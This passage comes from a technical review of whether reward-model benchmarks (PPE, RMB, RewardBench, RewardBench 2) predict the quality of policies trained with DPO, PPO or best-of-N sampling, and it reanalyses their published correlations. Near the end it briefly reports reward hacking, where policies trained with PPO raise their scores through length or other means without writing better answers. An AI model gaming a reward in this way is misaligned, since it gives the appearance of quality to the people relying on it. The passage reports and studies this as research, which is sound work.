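The improvement from 0.71 to 0.80 is also small for nine models. Frick and colleagues examined at least 74 combinations, from seven metrics in each of seven categories of human pairs and five metrics on each of the five correctness tests. The best of so many will tend to look better than it is. Worst-category accuracy needs a test on new reward models before anyone should prefer it to plain accuracy.

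### Correctness

The correctness tests are somewhat weaker predictors overall. Average accuracy over the five tests has a correlation of 0.60 with Arena Score. MATH is the best individual test, with a correlation of 0.75, slightly higher than the correlation for overall accuracy on the human pairs. Without the Athene models, the correlation for MATH falls to 0.58, which is still higher than the one for the human pairs.

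Choosing correct maths answers may predict votes from people who mostly ask about other things because it reflects a general ability to notice mistakes. It also has the advantage that a program, rather than a voter, decides which answer is right. But the result depends on the metric. PPE also measures how well a reward model's scores separate correct from incorrect answers across all 32 answers (the area under the ROC curve), and for MATH this has a correlation of only 0.52 with Arena Score. If either measure were a dependable predictor, the two correlations shouldn't differ this much, since both measure the same skill on the same prompts.

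### The negative correlation with RewardBench

Frick and colleagues chose popular, recent reward models that did well on RewardBench because these would be the hardest to tell apart. They found that, among these models, higher RewardBench scores went with lower Arena Scores.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* gives overall RewardBench scores for six of the nine reward models, and the software vendor Klu (2024) gives Nemotron's score in a copy of the leaderboard. Neither source gives scores for the two Athene models.

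| Reward model | RewardBench | Policy's Arena Score |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8% | 1173 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5% | 1176 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.2% | 1172 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4% | 1189 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2% | 1173 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.0% | 1200 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 87.6% | 1204 |

The correlation over these seven is −0.85, with a 95% interval of −0.98 to −0.28. The top three on RewardBench produced policies no better than the untrained model, while the bottom two produced the best policies in the table. The correlation is similar without the two Skywork models (r = −0.87), but including the Athene models could change it a lot. If both had scored 93% on RewardBench, the correlation over all nine would be −0.19.

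The two InternLM2 models are a useful comparison because they belong to the same series. The larger one does better on RewardBench and on PPE's correctness tests, but the policy trained with it scored 31 points lower than the smaller model's. The smaller model is more accurate only on the human pairs, by about one point.

Klu lists RewardBench Chat Hard scores of 87.1% for Nemotron and 76.8% for ArmoRM, but the policy trained with ArmoRM did better by 17 points. The overall scores show the same reversal, though this is only one comparison.

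A narrow range of RewardBench scores could explain a correlation near zero, but not one this negative. Voters' taste for long answers could contribute, since Chat Hard gives higher scores to reward models that resist polished but wrong answers, but the correlation is still −0.86 with style-controlled Arena Scores.

Another possibility is that developers had begun to train their reward models with RewardBench in mind, which raised the models' scores without making them better at judging ordinary answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* provides some indirect evidence for this. It compared 31 leading reward models and found that an increase from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench did not reliably come with higher scores on seven newer benchmarks. Sixteen of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data.

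Other benchmarks did not do much better on the six reward models that *Skywork-Reward-V2* covers. We compared its scores with the Arena Scores:

| Benchmark | r with Arena Score over six reward models |
|---|---|
| RewardBench | −0.84 |
| RewardBench 2 | −0.51 |
| RM-Bench (average accuracy) | −0.44 |
| PPE human pairs | −0.11 |
| PPE correctness | 0.14 |

With six models, a correlation has to be above 0.81 or below -0.81 to be significant, so only the RewardBench result is distinguishable from zero. None of the five benchmarks would have helped a developer choose among these six models. The negative correlations don't mean that a developer should look for low scores, because all six reward models were near the top of the leaderboard, and a bad reward model could have produced a much worse policy than any of these did.

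### Length and style

Style control changed the policies' scores by only two to seven points, and the scores with and without it have a correlation of 0.997. On the main Chatbot Arena leaderboard, by contrast, style control moved some models by ten places or more. The effect was probably smaller here because the nine policies are all versions of the same model, trained on its own answers, so they had less room to differ in style.

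The two Athene policies lost the most, seven and six points. Athene-RM-70B's policy still led the untrained model by 32 points, down from 38, so style explains only a small part of its success. The correlation between accuracy on the human pairs and Arena Score fell from 0.71 to 0.66. Frick and colleagues likewise found a slight drop for the human preference metrics and no change for the correctness metrics, which they take as a sign that correctness may be less sensitive to style.

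To check how much a reward model relies on length, PPE reports results separately for pairs in which voters chose the shorter answer. Frick and colleagues ran a scorer that uses only the length of an answer. It got 6% of the shorter-answer pairs right, but 59.8% of all the human pairs, which is more than Nemotron, OffsetBias or Skywork-Reward-Gemma. A reward model can therefore match some of the most popular ones on the human pairs using length alone. The length-only scorer gets 46% on the correctness tests, so using both parts of PPE would reveal its weakness.

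The pairs in which voters preferred the shorter answer resemble RM-Bench's hard comparisons, but their labels come from human votes, so they are known to reflect people's preferences. A reward model that does well on these pairs either isn't swayed by length or is biased towards short answers.

Accuracy on these pairs did not predict which policies did well. Nemotron had the highest accuracy (62.7%) but its policy ranked last, while the policy trained with InternLM2-7B, which had the lowest accuracy (45.8%), ranked third. The correlation between accuracy and Arena Score is −0.36, or −0.37 with style control. With nine models, neither correlation is significant.

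Accuracy on the pairs where the longer answer won was more informative. From the length-only scorer's results, we estimate that the shorter answer won about 41% of the time, which implies that InternLM2-7B got about 73% of the remaining pairs right and Nemotron only 57%. Nemotron did well when the shorter answer won, but it judged long answers poorly. Across the nine models, accuracy on the remaining pairs has a correlation of roughly 0.74 with Arena Score. Resisting length bias helps little if a reward model does it by undervaluing long answers that deserve to win.

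### One base model and one training method

Frick and colleagues say that cost limited them to nine reward models, and that their results apply to one base model and one training method. A different policy would write different answers, and a reward model that is good at comparing Llama's answers may be worse at comparing another model's.

The choice of DPO matters more for interpreting the metrics, because the reward models never scored answers the policies wrote after training began. Frick and colleagues note that PPO may cause more over-optimisation, where the policy's reward keeps rising while its answers get worse, and may need different qualities in a reward model. PPE includes metrics intended to detect over-optimisation, such as the quality of the answer a reward model picks from 32 candidates. These metrics predicted the DPO results less well than accuracy did, but they might be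 more useful for PPO.

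## RMB: pairwise and best-of-N accuracy against alignment benchmarks

PPE's training results come from a single base model. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) tested reward models on several policies, but only used them to select answers and didn't train anything. It reports that accuracy on its new benchmark correlates positively with results on external benchmarks, including Arena-Hard, while RewardBench scores correlate poorly with the same results.

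### Scenarios and labels

RMB has 37 helpfulness scenarios, from translation to role play, and 12 harmlessness scenarios, such as privacy and self-harm. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers dropped prompts that a weak model already handled well, then collected answers from 14 language models of very different quality.

GPT-4 Turbo first listed up to five features that a good answer to the prompt should have, then scored each answer from 1 to 5, mostly by how many of those features the answer had. Two answers to the same prompt can form a pair if their scores differ by less than 2.5 points, which leaves out the easiest comparisons. There are 17,131 pairs in the paper's tables.

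In a sample of 200 pairs, GPT-4's labels matched those of three human annotators 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness. The helpfulness figure is about the same as RewardBench's (74.8%), and the annotators agreed with one another only 70% of the time. Before choosing, the annotators read GPT-4's list of features and five more from Claude 3 Opus, which may explain some of the agreement.

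In one of the paper's examples, a user wrote "It's very hard to use. Can you please tell me why?" without saying what "it" was. Claude 3 Opus briefly asked for more details, while Gemini Pro wrote ten headed lists of reasons why products in general can be hard to use. GPT-4 preferred Gemini Pro's answer, though plenty of people would have preferred the question. A reward model that favors long, formatted answers would get this example right, but a single example can't show how common such labels are.

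### Why the list test is stricter

RMB's second test gives the reward model one winning answer and a list of at least two worse ones. The reward model passes only if it scores the winner above every answer on the list. With M lists and P_i worse answers in list i,

$$\text{list accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\prod_{j=1}^{P_i} g(w_i, l_{ij})$$

where g is 1 if the reward model scores the winner w above the loser l, and 0 otherwise. A single mistake makes the whole product zero.

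Suppose two reward models judge three lists, each with a winner and three losers:

| | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 | Pairwise accuracy | List accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model X | 2 of 3 right | 2 of 3 right | 2 of 3 right | 67% | 0% |
| Reward model Y | 3 of 3 right | 3 of 3 right | 0 of 3 right | 67% | 67% |

Both reward models make three mistakes in nine comparisons, but X makes at least one in every list, while Y makes all three in the same list. One overrated answer is enough to make best-of-N sampling pick the wrong answer, so X would be the worse reward model for it.

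The leaderboard has 19 models, eight of which are ordinary reward models that output a score. The rest are language models acting as judges.

| Reward model | Helpfulness, lists | Helpfulness, pairs | Harmlessness, lists | Harmlessness, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 67.9% | 81.8% | 54.3% | 69.3% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 63.6% | 78.7% | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.7% | 78.1% | 60.3% | 75.9% |
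| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.6% | 78.2% | 56.3% | 71.2% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 60.4% | 77.4% | 67.4% | 79.5% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 58.5% | 76.3% | 49.9% | 67.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 47.2% | 65.3% | 56.1% | 72.1% |
| Tülu 2.5 13B preference mix | 35.5% | 56.2% | 35.1% | 54.5% |

Starling has the best overall score of the eight but comes fifth on helpfulness, so a developer who cares about arena results should look at the helpfulness columns. Zhou and colleagues describe a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, because their top ten models' rankings on the two goals have a correlation of −0.57. This negative correlation is probably an effect of looking only at the top ten, since a model that is weak on one goal has to be strong on the other to be included. Across all 19 models, the list accuracies on the two goals have a Spearman correlation of 0.55.

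The paper also breaks list accuracy down by task, but the helpfulness figures look like running totals. For every model, the code figure equals the overall helpfulness figure. The paper gives Skywork-Reward-Llama 60.9% on classification, which is impossible for that task alone because it has 31 lists, and getting 18 right would give 58.1% and 19 would give 61.3%. Running totals make the tasks look more alike than they are, which undermines the paper's conclusion that top reward models do about equally well across helpfulness tasks.

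The pairwise figures don't have this problem, and they vary a lot. Skywork-Reward-Llama ranks first of the eight reward models on code (86.9%) but sixth on chat (71.1%).

### Choosing among five answers

To test the correlation, Zhou and colleagues had a policy write five answers to each prompt and had each reward model select the one it scored highest. They then graded the selected answers on external benchmarks, ranked the reward models by the results, and used Spearman's rho to compare this ranking with those from RMB and RewardBench. They left out language model judges because these would have needed too many comparisons, and they did not use PPO because they considered it slow and unstable.

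They matched policies to benchmarks by difficulty, as the paper's 2025 conference version shows:

| External benchmark | What it measures | Source of the five answers |
|---|---|---|
| MixEval | Questions with known answers | Yi-1.5-6B-Chat; ChatGLM3-6B; or five small models, one answer each |
| MixEval-Hard | A harder subset of MixEval | DeepSeek-V2.5; Qwen2.5-72B; or Mistral Large |
| Arena-Hard | Wins against a baseline, according to a judge | DeepSeek-V2.5; Qwen2.5-72B; or Mistral Large |
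| AdvBench | Safety against harmful requests | The same sources as for MixEval |

Arena-Hard is the only arena-style evaluation here, as the experiment did not include AlpacaEval or MT-Bench.

That makes 12 combinations of benchmark and answer source, each with a correlation for RMB's lists, RMB's pairs and RewardBench. Zhou and colleagues report that RMB's correlations are positive across the external benchmarks, that the list test generally correlates better than the pair test, and that RewardBench correlates poorly. They give the 36 coefficients only as bars on a chart whose axis runs from −0.4 to 0.8. A summary chart with one value per external benchmark has an axis that ends at 0.6, so RMB's typical correlation is probably no higher than 0.6.

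Zhou and colleagues also tried to reduce label noise by having two large language models judge each pair ten times and giving more weight to pairs with consistent verdicts. This did not improve the correlations.

### At most eight reward models

The paper doesn't report how many reward models were in the correlation test, but the leaderboard has only eight of the right kind. With eight models, rho has to reach 0.74 to be significant, and a rho of 0.6 would have a 95% interval of roughly −0.18 to 0.92. The 12 combinations reuse the same reward models, so they are not 12 independent tests. The eight also include two Skywork models and two InternLM2 models.

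Two of the eight reward models are far behind the others on helpfulness. The Tülu model gets barely more than half of the pairs right, and Skywork-Reward-Gemma is 11 points behind the next model on best-of-N lists. If the Tülu model also made the worst choices on an external benchmark and the other seven were in random order, the expected rho would still be 0.33. If Skywork-Reward-Gemma also came second to last and the remaining six were in random order, it would be 0.58.

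RMB could therefore get correlations of about the reported size if it only separated two weak reward models from the other six, even if it couldn't rank those six. The paper has no table of each reward model's results on the external benchmarks, so readers can't check whether this happened.

### Lists against pairs

There is very little evidence for the claim that lists predict better than pairs, because the two tests rank these eight reward models almost identically. On helpfulness, the only difference is that Skywork-Reward-Llama ranks third and InternLM2-7B fourth on lists, and the order is reversed on pairs. The gap between these two models is a tenth of a percentage point on both tests, or about two lists out of 2,109 and ten pairs out of 10,067. On harmlessness, the only difference is that InternLM2-7B and Skywork-Reward-Gemma, which are next to each other in the ranking, swap places.

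If Zhou and colleagues used all eight reward models and these scores, whether best-of-N or pairwise accuracy correlates better with the Arena-Hard ranking depends only on the order of two reward models that RMB can't distinguish. Best-of-N accuracy does better if Skywork-Reward-Llama ranks above InternLM2-7B. Each place between them adds 0.024 to the difference in rho, so the advantage of best-of-N accuracy can't exceed 0.17.

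The list test still has a good argument in its favor, since it resembles how best-of-N sampling uses a reward model. It also spreads the models out more, as helpfulness scores across the leaderboard have a standard deviation of 12.1 points on lists and 7.6 on pairs. But testing whether it predicts better than the pair test would require reward models that the two tests rank differently.

### The comparison with RewardBench

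One reward model could also explain much of RewardBench's poor result. Five of the eight reward models have overall RewardBench scores in the table of PPE results above. Of those five, Skywork-Reward-Gemma ranks first on RewardBench but last on RMB's helpfulness lists. The rho between the two benchmarks' rankings is −0.20 with this model included and 0.60 without it.

A later team got a much higher accuracy for Skywork-Reward-Gemma on PPE than Frick and colleagues did. If Zhou and colleagues also ran the model incorrectly, the error would probably have lowered both its RMB score and the quality of the answers it picked. This would raise RMB's correlation, and it would lower RewardBench's if the model's RewardBench score came from a correct run.

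### A shared judge and no style control

GPT-4 Turbo produced RMB's labels and is also Arena-Hard's standard judge, so its biases could raise the correlation between scores on the two benchmarks. LMArena made a related criticism when it introduced PPE, arguing that labels from a language model judge introduce bias even if people verify them.

Shared taste probably doesn't explain everything, because RMB also correlates positively with MixEval, whose questions have known answers. But shared taste could affect the Arena-Hard result most, and that is the only result that bears directly on arena performance.

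Style control would have removed some of this shared taste, but Zhou and colleagues don't mention using it. It was available, since RM-Bench came out the same month as RMB with style-controlled Arena-Hard results. Picking from five answers by one policy leaves less room for differences in style than training does, but a reward model that always picks the longest of the five will still select noticeably longer answers on average.

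### Human votes and larger tests

Frick and colleagues collected votes that can be used to check this with a different judge. Their experiment included nine reward models, five of which are among RMB's eight. Across these five, Spearman's rho between benchmark scores and the policies' Arena Scores is 0.67 for RMB's helpfulness lists, 0.87 for its pairs and −0.56 for RewardBench.

None of these results is statistically significant with five models. They match Zhou and colleagues' finding that RMB predicts better than RewardBench, this time with human voters and policies actually trained with the reward models. They differ from that paper on whether best-of-N or pairwise accuracy predicts better, because of the same near-tie. The InternLM2-7B policy scored 28 points higher than the Skywork-Reward-Llama policy, and the pairwise test happens to put InternLM2-7B ahead by 0.1 points.

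A much larger study of the same kind supports the idea that benchmark accuracy predicts how well a reward model selects answers. Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with best-of-16 results for 113 reward models and found the benchmark strongly predictive. With that many models, two weak ones can't produce the correlation by themselves. The relationship between benchmark scores and training results was less straightforward, because those results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same lineage.

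## Tülu 2.5 and RewardBench 2: reward model scores and PPO results

Reward model benchmark scores are much worse at predicting the results of PPO than the results of best-of-N sampling. Most of the evidence comes from two projects at the Allen Institute for AI, Tülu 2.5 in 2024 and RewardBench 2 in 2025.

### A bigger reward model for Tülu 2.5

The four reward models in the RM-Bench test on Arena-Hard were a small part of the Tülu 2.5 project. Ivison and colleagues also enlarged the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters while keeping the policy at 13 billion. This improved results on maths tests by up to 5%, but other results only marginally.

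In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, co-author Nathan Lambert reported that replacing an older preference dataset with a better one, UltraFeedback, added 2.9 points to the policy's average score, and that switching from DPO to PPO added another 1.2. He wrote that the 70-billion-parameter reward model then raised some scores but not others, "and not reliably".

Lambert also warned against trusting the policies' AlpacaEval results. The PPO policies had high length-controlled win rates, but Lambert found them "extremely yappy and a little unhinged". A reward model could therefore produce a policy that scored well on AlpacaEval but that its developers found tiresome to talk to.

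### Six domains in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 partly to predict training results better than the original RewardBench did. They presented it at ICLR 2026, and their abstract describes its scores as "highly correlated with downstream performance". It has 1,865 prompts in six domains:

| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Prefer an accurate answer to three with errors, some of them planted |
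| Precise instruction following | 160 | Prefer the answer that obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Maths | 183 | Prefer the correct solution |
| Safety | 450 | Prefer a proper refusal to three answers that comply |
| Focus | 495 | Prefer the answer to the question the user asked |
| Ties | 102 | Score all correct answers above all wrong ones, without strong preferences among the correct ones |

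Ties is the only subset that doesn't use the format of one right answer and three wrong ones. Its questions have several correct answers, as in "Name a color of the rainbow", where a reward model should give red and green similar scores. A model's result on Ties depends partly on whether the gap between its scores for correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among its scores for correct ones.

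About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are unpublished questions from real users. Malik and colleagues checked all the prompts against twenty common language model evaluations and found no overlap, so the benchmark avoids the shared prompts that weaken RM-Bench's AlpacaEval test.

The overall score is an unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 102 Ties prompts count as much as the 495 Focus prompts. We estimate that its standard error is about 1.3 points for a typical good reward model, with most of the error coming from the three smallest domains.

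Focus, the successor to Chat Hard, uses LLMBar's method, in which the wrong answers are answers to slightly altered questions. In one example, a user asked for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The three wrong answers discuss the bomb's effects on international relations, its environmental impact and American public opinion. Malik and colleagues checked the method by hand but did not check every example.

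A reward model's Focus score depends heavily on its training data. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Tülu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on example answers, using two collections of preference data. The best model trained on Tülu's own collection scored 71.3% on Focus and 74.3% on Factuality. The best model trained on the Skywork collection, which its creators selected to do well on existing benchmarks, scored 93.7% on Focus but only 62.9% on Factuality.

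### Choosing the best of 16

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling. Tülu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven evaluations, each reward model picked one, and the researchers graded the picks. Across the reward models, the average score on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average score on the seven evaluations. The 95% interval would be 0.82 to 0.91 if the reward models were independent, but many share a base model or training data, so the true uncertainty is larger.

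AlpacaEval 2 is the only arena-style test among the seven. The others measure maths (GSM8K and MATH), programming (HumanEval+), instruction following (IFEval), factual recall (PopQA) and reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard). The 0.87 is therefore mostly a correlation with getting answers right. Malik and colleagues report relatively low correlations for IFEval and PopQA, which suggests that the correlation for AlpacaEval 2 was higher.

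Factuality predicted the best-of-16 results better than any other domain. Focus and Ties were among the weaker predictors, even though Focus seems closest to chat. Malik and colleagues argue that these two domains may still be worth having, because none of the seven evaluations directly tests the skills they measure.

The choice of policy probably raised the correlation too. Malik and colleagues also tried generating the answers with three stronger models: Tülu 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. More of these models' 16 answers were correct, so the reward model's choice mattered less, and results on the different evaluations no longer correlated with one another. The researchers chose the weaker model because it gave a clearer signal. That is reasonable for comparing reward models, but the benchmark will probably be less useful to a team with a strong policy than 0.87 implies.

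### Seventeen PPO runs

For the training test, Malik and colleagues ran PPO on Tülu 3 8B SFT with each of 17 reward models they had trained. They graded each policy by its average score on nine tasks from the Tülu 3 evaluation suite, not by an arena win rate. Even if one of those tasks is an arena-style test such as AlpacaEval 2, a nine-point gain on that task alone would raise the average by only one point.

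The starting policy scored 54.1. Tülu 3 8B DPO, which the institute trained from the same policy on the Tülu preference data, scored 60.3. The table shows all 17 runs, numbered as in the paper. "RL" marks a later version of Tülu 3 8B that had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

| | Reward model's base | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | PPO average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
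| 1 | Tülu 3 8B RL | Tülu + Skywork | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| 2 | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu + Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| 3 | Tülu 3 8B RL | Tülu + Skywork | 64.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| 4 | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| 5 | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| 6 | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| 7 | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| 8 | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
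| 9 | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| 10 | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, flipped | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| 11 | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, flipped | 22.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| 12 | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| 13 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu + Skywork | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| 14 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu + Skywork | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| 15 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
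| 16 | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| 17 | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

Malik and colleagues deliberately made reward models 10 to 12 bad by training them on data with flipped preferences, where the worse answer was labeled as the better one. Model 12 scores far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it has learned to prefer wrong answers. Model 10 scores well above 25%, so presumably only some of its labels were flipped.

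The benchmark does identify the bad reward models. PPO with number 12 made the policy much worse, number 11 left its performance unchanged, and number 10 improved it by 2.3 points.

Among the first nine reward models, a higher benchmark score did not come with a better policy. Their RewardBench 2 scores range from 49.8 to 68.5, but their policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best policy came from the model with the second-lowest benchmark score. In a linear fit to these nine runs, ten extra points on RewardBench 2 correspond to a change of −0.2 points in the policy's average, with a 95% interval of −0.7 to 0.4. The interval is narrow enough to show that any effect is small compared with the 5 or 6 points that all nine policies gained from training.

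Some of the remaining differences are noise. Malik and colleagues list identical settings for reward models 4 and 7, yet the resulting policies differ by 0.8 points. Reward models 13 and 14 also share settings with each other, and their policies differ by 1.3 points. The first nine policies span only 1.2 points, and no benchmark could reliably predict differences that small.

How Malik and colleagues selected policies may also have made the results look more alike. For each reward model, they tried various PPO settings, saved the policy at several points and reported the best copy. If a weak reward model made the policy worse late in training, the reported score could come from an earlier copy and not show the decline. A developer who trains for a fixed number of steps, without evaluating saved copies as carefully, is not protected from that decline.

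### What the correlation depends on

The correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPO results depends almost entirely on which reward models we include. We calculated it from the table:

| Reward models | Number | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.72 |
| Without number 12 | 16 | 0.21 |
| Without the three trained on flipped preferences | 14 | −0.72 |
| The first nine | 9 | −0.26 |

Spearman's rho over all 17 reward models is −0.04. Reward model 12 has extreme leverage and alone accounts for most of the 0.72 correlation. The −0.72 correlation is no more trustworthy as a general result, because it comes from comparing the first nine reward models with the last five, which have high benchmark scores but differ from the policy in their base model or training data.

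Across the same 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of 0.91 with best-of-16 results. This correlation falls much less than the PPO correlation when reward models are excluded, to 0.87 without number 12 and 0.65 with all three flipped ones removed. Number 13 has the highest benchmark score and is also the best of the 17 for best-of-16 sampling. With PPO, however, it produces a policy 6.2 points below the best one and only 0.4 points above the untrained model.

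Among the 14 reward models with normal training labels, best-of-16 and PPO results have a correlation of −0.54, so running your own best-of-16 test is not a safe substitute for a PPO run.

Other benchmarks would not have rescued the developer. Malik and colleagues also scored the 17 reward models on RM-Bench, both parts of PPE and the original RewardBench, and the correlations with PPO results follow the same pattern:

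| Benchmark | r, all 17 | r, without number 12 | r, first nine | rho, all 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.72 | 0.21 | −0.26 | −0.04 |
| RM-Bench | 0.85 | 0.35 | −0.32 | 0.07 |
| PPE human pairs | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| PPE correctness | 0.78 | 0.08 | −0.44 | 0.02 |
| RewardBench | 0.81 | 0.14 | −0.10 | −0.07 |

PPE's human pairs are slightly ahead in every column, but the differences are too small to mean much, and no correlation over the first nine is significant. The five benchmarks also correlate strongly with one another across these 17 reward models (0.89 to 0.98), again partly because of the flipped models.

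Focus scores predict PPO results particularly badly. We could match seven of the Tülu-based reward models to their Focus scores using their training settings. (The column headings in one of the paper's appendix tables are in the wrong order, but we identified the Focus column from a row that also appears elsewhere.) The two models trained on Skywork data score 82.6% and 93.7% on Focus, and their policies averaged 58.5 and 57.0. The five trained on Tülu data score only 57% to 67%, but their policies all did better, averaging 59.5 to 60.7. The difference in training data is a more plausible cause than the Focus scores themselves. Still, the reward model with the highest Focus score produced the worst policy of the seven.

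### Why lineage matters

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same lineage as the policy. Their table includes two fairly clean comparisons between reward models that share preference data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, and differ only in the base model. With the combined data, the policy scored 60.4 using the Tülu-based reward model and 54.5 and 55.8 using the two Llama-based ones. With Tülu data alone, it scored 59.5 and 60.3 using two Tülu-based reward models and 56.4 using the Llama-based one. The Llama-based reward models lowered the policy's score by about 3 to 6 points, which is most of what PPO could have added. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker KL penalty and saw the same gap.

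Here, a difference in "lineage" means only a difference in fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tülu models all start from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, so it is surprising that they differ this much.

The preference data also has a smaller effect. Reward model 17 has the same base and settings as models 4 and 7 but was trained on Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO runs. Its policy scored 1 to 2 points lower. Training on both Skywork and Tülu data eliminated the drop.

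The three Llama-based reward models ranked first, second and third of the 17 in the best-of-16 test, where Tülu 3 8B SFT also wrote the answers. They can therefore judge the starting policy's answers well, and the trouble must start during training. They may misjudge the new kinds of answers the policy produces as it changes, or their scores may give PPO a poor signal to learn from. A reward model can rank answers correctly but score them so close together that training makes little progress. Malik and colleagues mention this possibility, but their experiments don't show which explanation is right.

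In a separate experiment in the paper, Malik and colleagues had their reward models rank answers by eight language models to 977 prompts. The reward models slightly favored answers from their own base model or its relatives. A Llama-based reward model may therefore push a Tülu policy to sound like Llama Instruct, which would not necessarily make it better at the nine tasks, though this is speculation.

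Lineage can't be the only reason best-of-N and PPO results differ. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trained several kinds of reward model from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and used them on a policy from the same family, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. Three kinds, including an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, did about equally well in best-of-N sampling. In PPO, two of the three soon made the policy worse through reward hacking, in which the policy gets high scores without writing better answers. The paper measured quality with another, larger reward model, so its results show a difference between the two methods but are weak evidence of what people would prefer.

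The lineage effect may also be specific to PPO. In the DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B shared the policy's base model but brought no gain, while InternLM2-7B-Reward, from an unrelated family, produced the third-best policy. Those reward models ranked answers written before training, which is closer to best-of-N sampling than to PPO.

All of the evidence for a lineage effect comes from one policy and three Llama-based reward models. Malik and colleagues tested only reward models that use the same tokenizer as the policy, because PPO is complicated to set up otherwise. This excluded reward models based on Qwen and Gemma, including several at the top of the leaderboard. They also trained all 17 reward models themselves, so they tested none of the popular downloadable ones. The effect is large enough to take seriously, but its size may differ for other models.

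### The same question on Arena-Hard

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with reward models of different sizes and evaluated the policies on Arena-Hard with style control, a closer proxy for arena performance. The largest reward model, with 72 billion parameters, gave the best results. The paper found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a higher Arena-Hard score, and that a reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more.

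The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model earned higher rewards mainly by writing longer answers, and the researchers suspect that any gain on Arena-Hard came mostly from length. With the largest reward model, answer length stayed much more stable during training.

The larger reward model also raised the policy's result on AIME 2025, a maths competition, by around 3%, while programming results differed by less than 1%. Tülu 2.5's clearest gains were in maths too, but unlike NVIDIA's policy, it gained little on general chat from a larger reward model. This difference may have arisen because NVIDIA's policy was a newer and stronger model, and because style control removes some of the noise that length adds, but either project's result could be particular to its set-up.

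### Copy the recipe

Malik and colleagues advise teams that use PPO to "take the recipe" of a top reward model (its preference data and training settings) instead of downloading the model. The team would apply the recipe to its own model, so that the reward model and the policy share a lineage.

Lambert gave the same advice in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, and added that teams can use the highest-scoring reward model in their domain for best-of-N sampling or data filtering. The 113-model test supports this for best-of-N sampling. The advice is less certain for filtering. Frick and colleagues used reward models similarly, to label pairs of answers for DPO, and the top scorers on the original RewardBench did poorly. RewardBench 2 might predict results better. Malik and colleagues found signs that developers had tuned their reward models to the first version, since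 scores on the two versions agreed less for outside reward models than for the team's own.

The advice about recipes is sound for the choice of base model, since starting from the team's own model avoids a loss of several points. But the 17 runs give no evidence that a higher-scoring recipe works better once the base model is right. Adding Skywork data to Tülu's raised the RewardBench 2 score from 50–60 to 65–69, yet the three policies trained with those reward models averaged 60.0, compared with 60.1 for the six whose reward models used Tülu data alone. A team in this position could use the benchmark to check that its reward model isn't broken, then put its remaining compute into trying several PPO runs.

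## Scoring reasons and specific preferences instead of overall verdicts

In the RewardBench 2 experiments, no benchmark predicted which of several decent reward models would work best with PPO, possibly because overall accuracy is too coarse a measure. Three studies published between November 2025 and April 2026 scored something narrower: the reasons a reward model gives, the qualities it can detect in an answer, or how well it reflects one user's preferences. Each reports that its scores correlate better with policy results than those of existing benchmarks.

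### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

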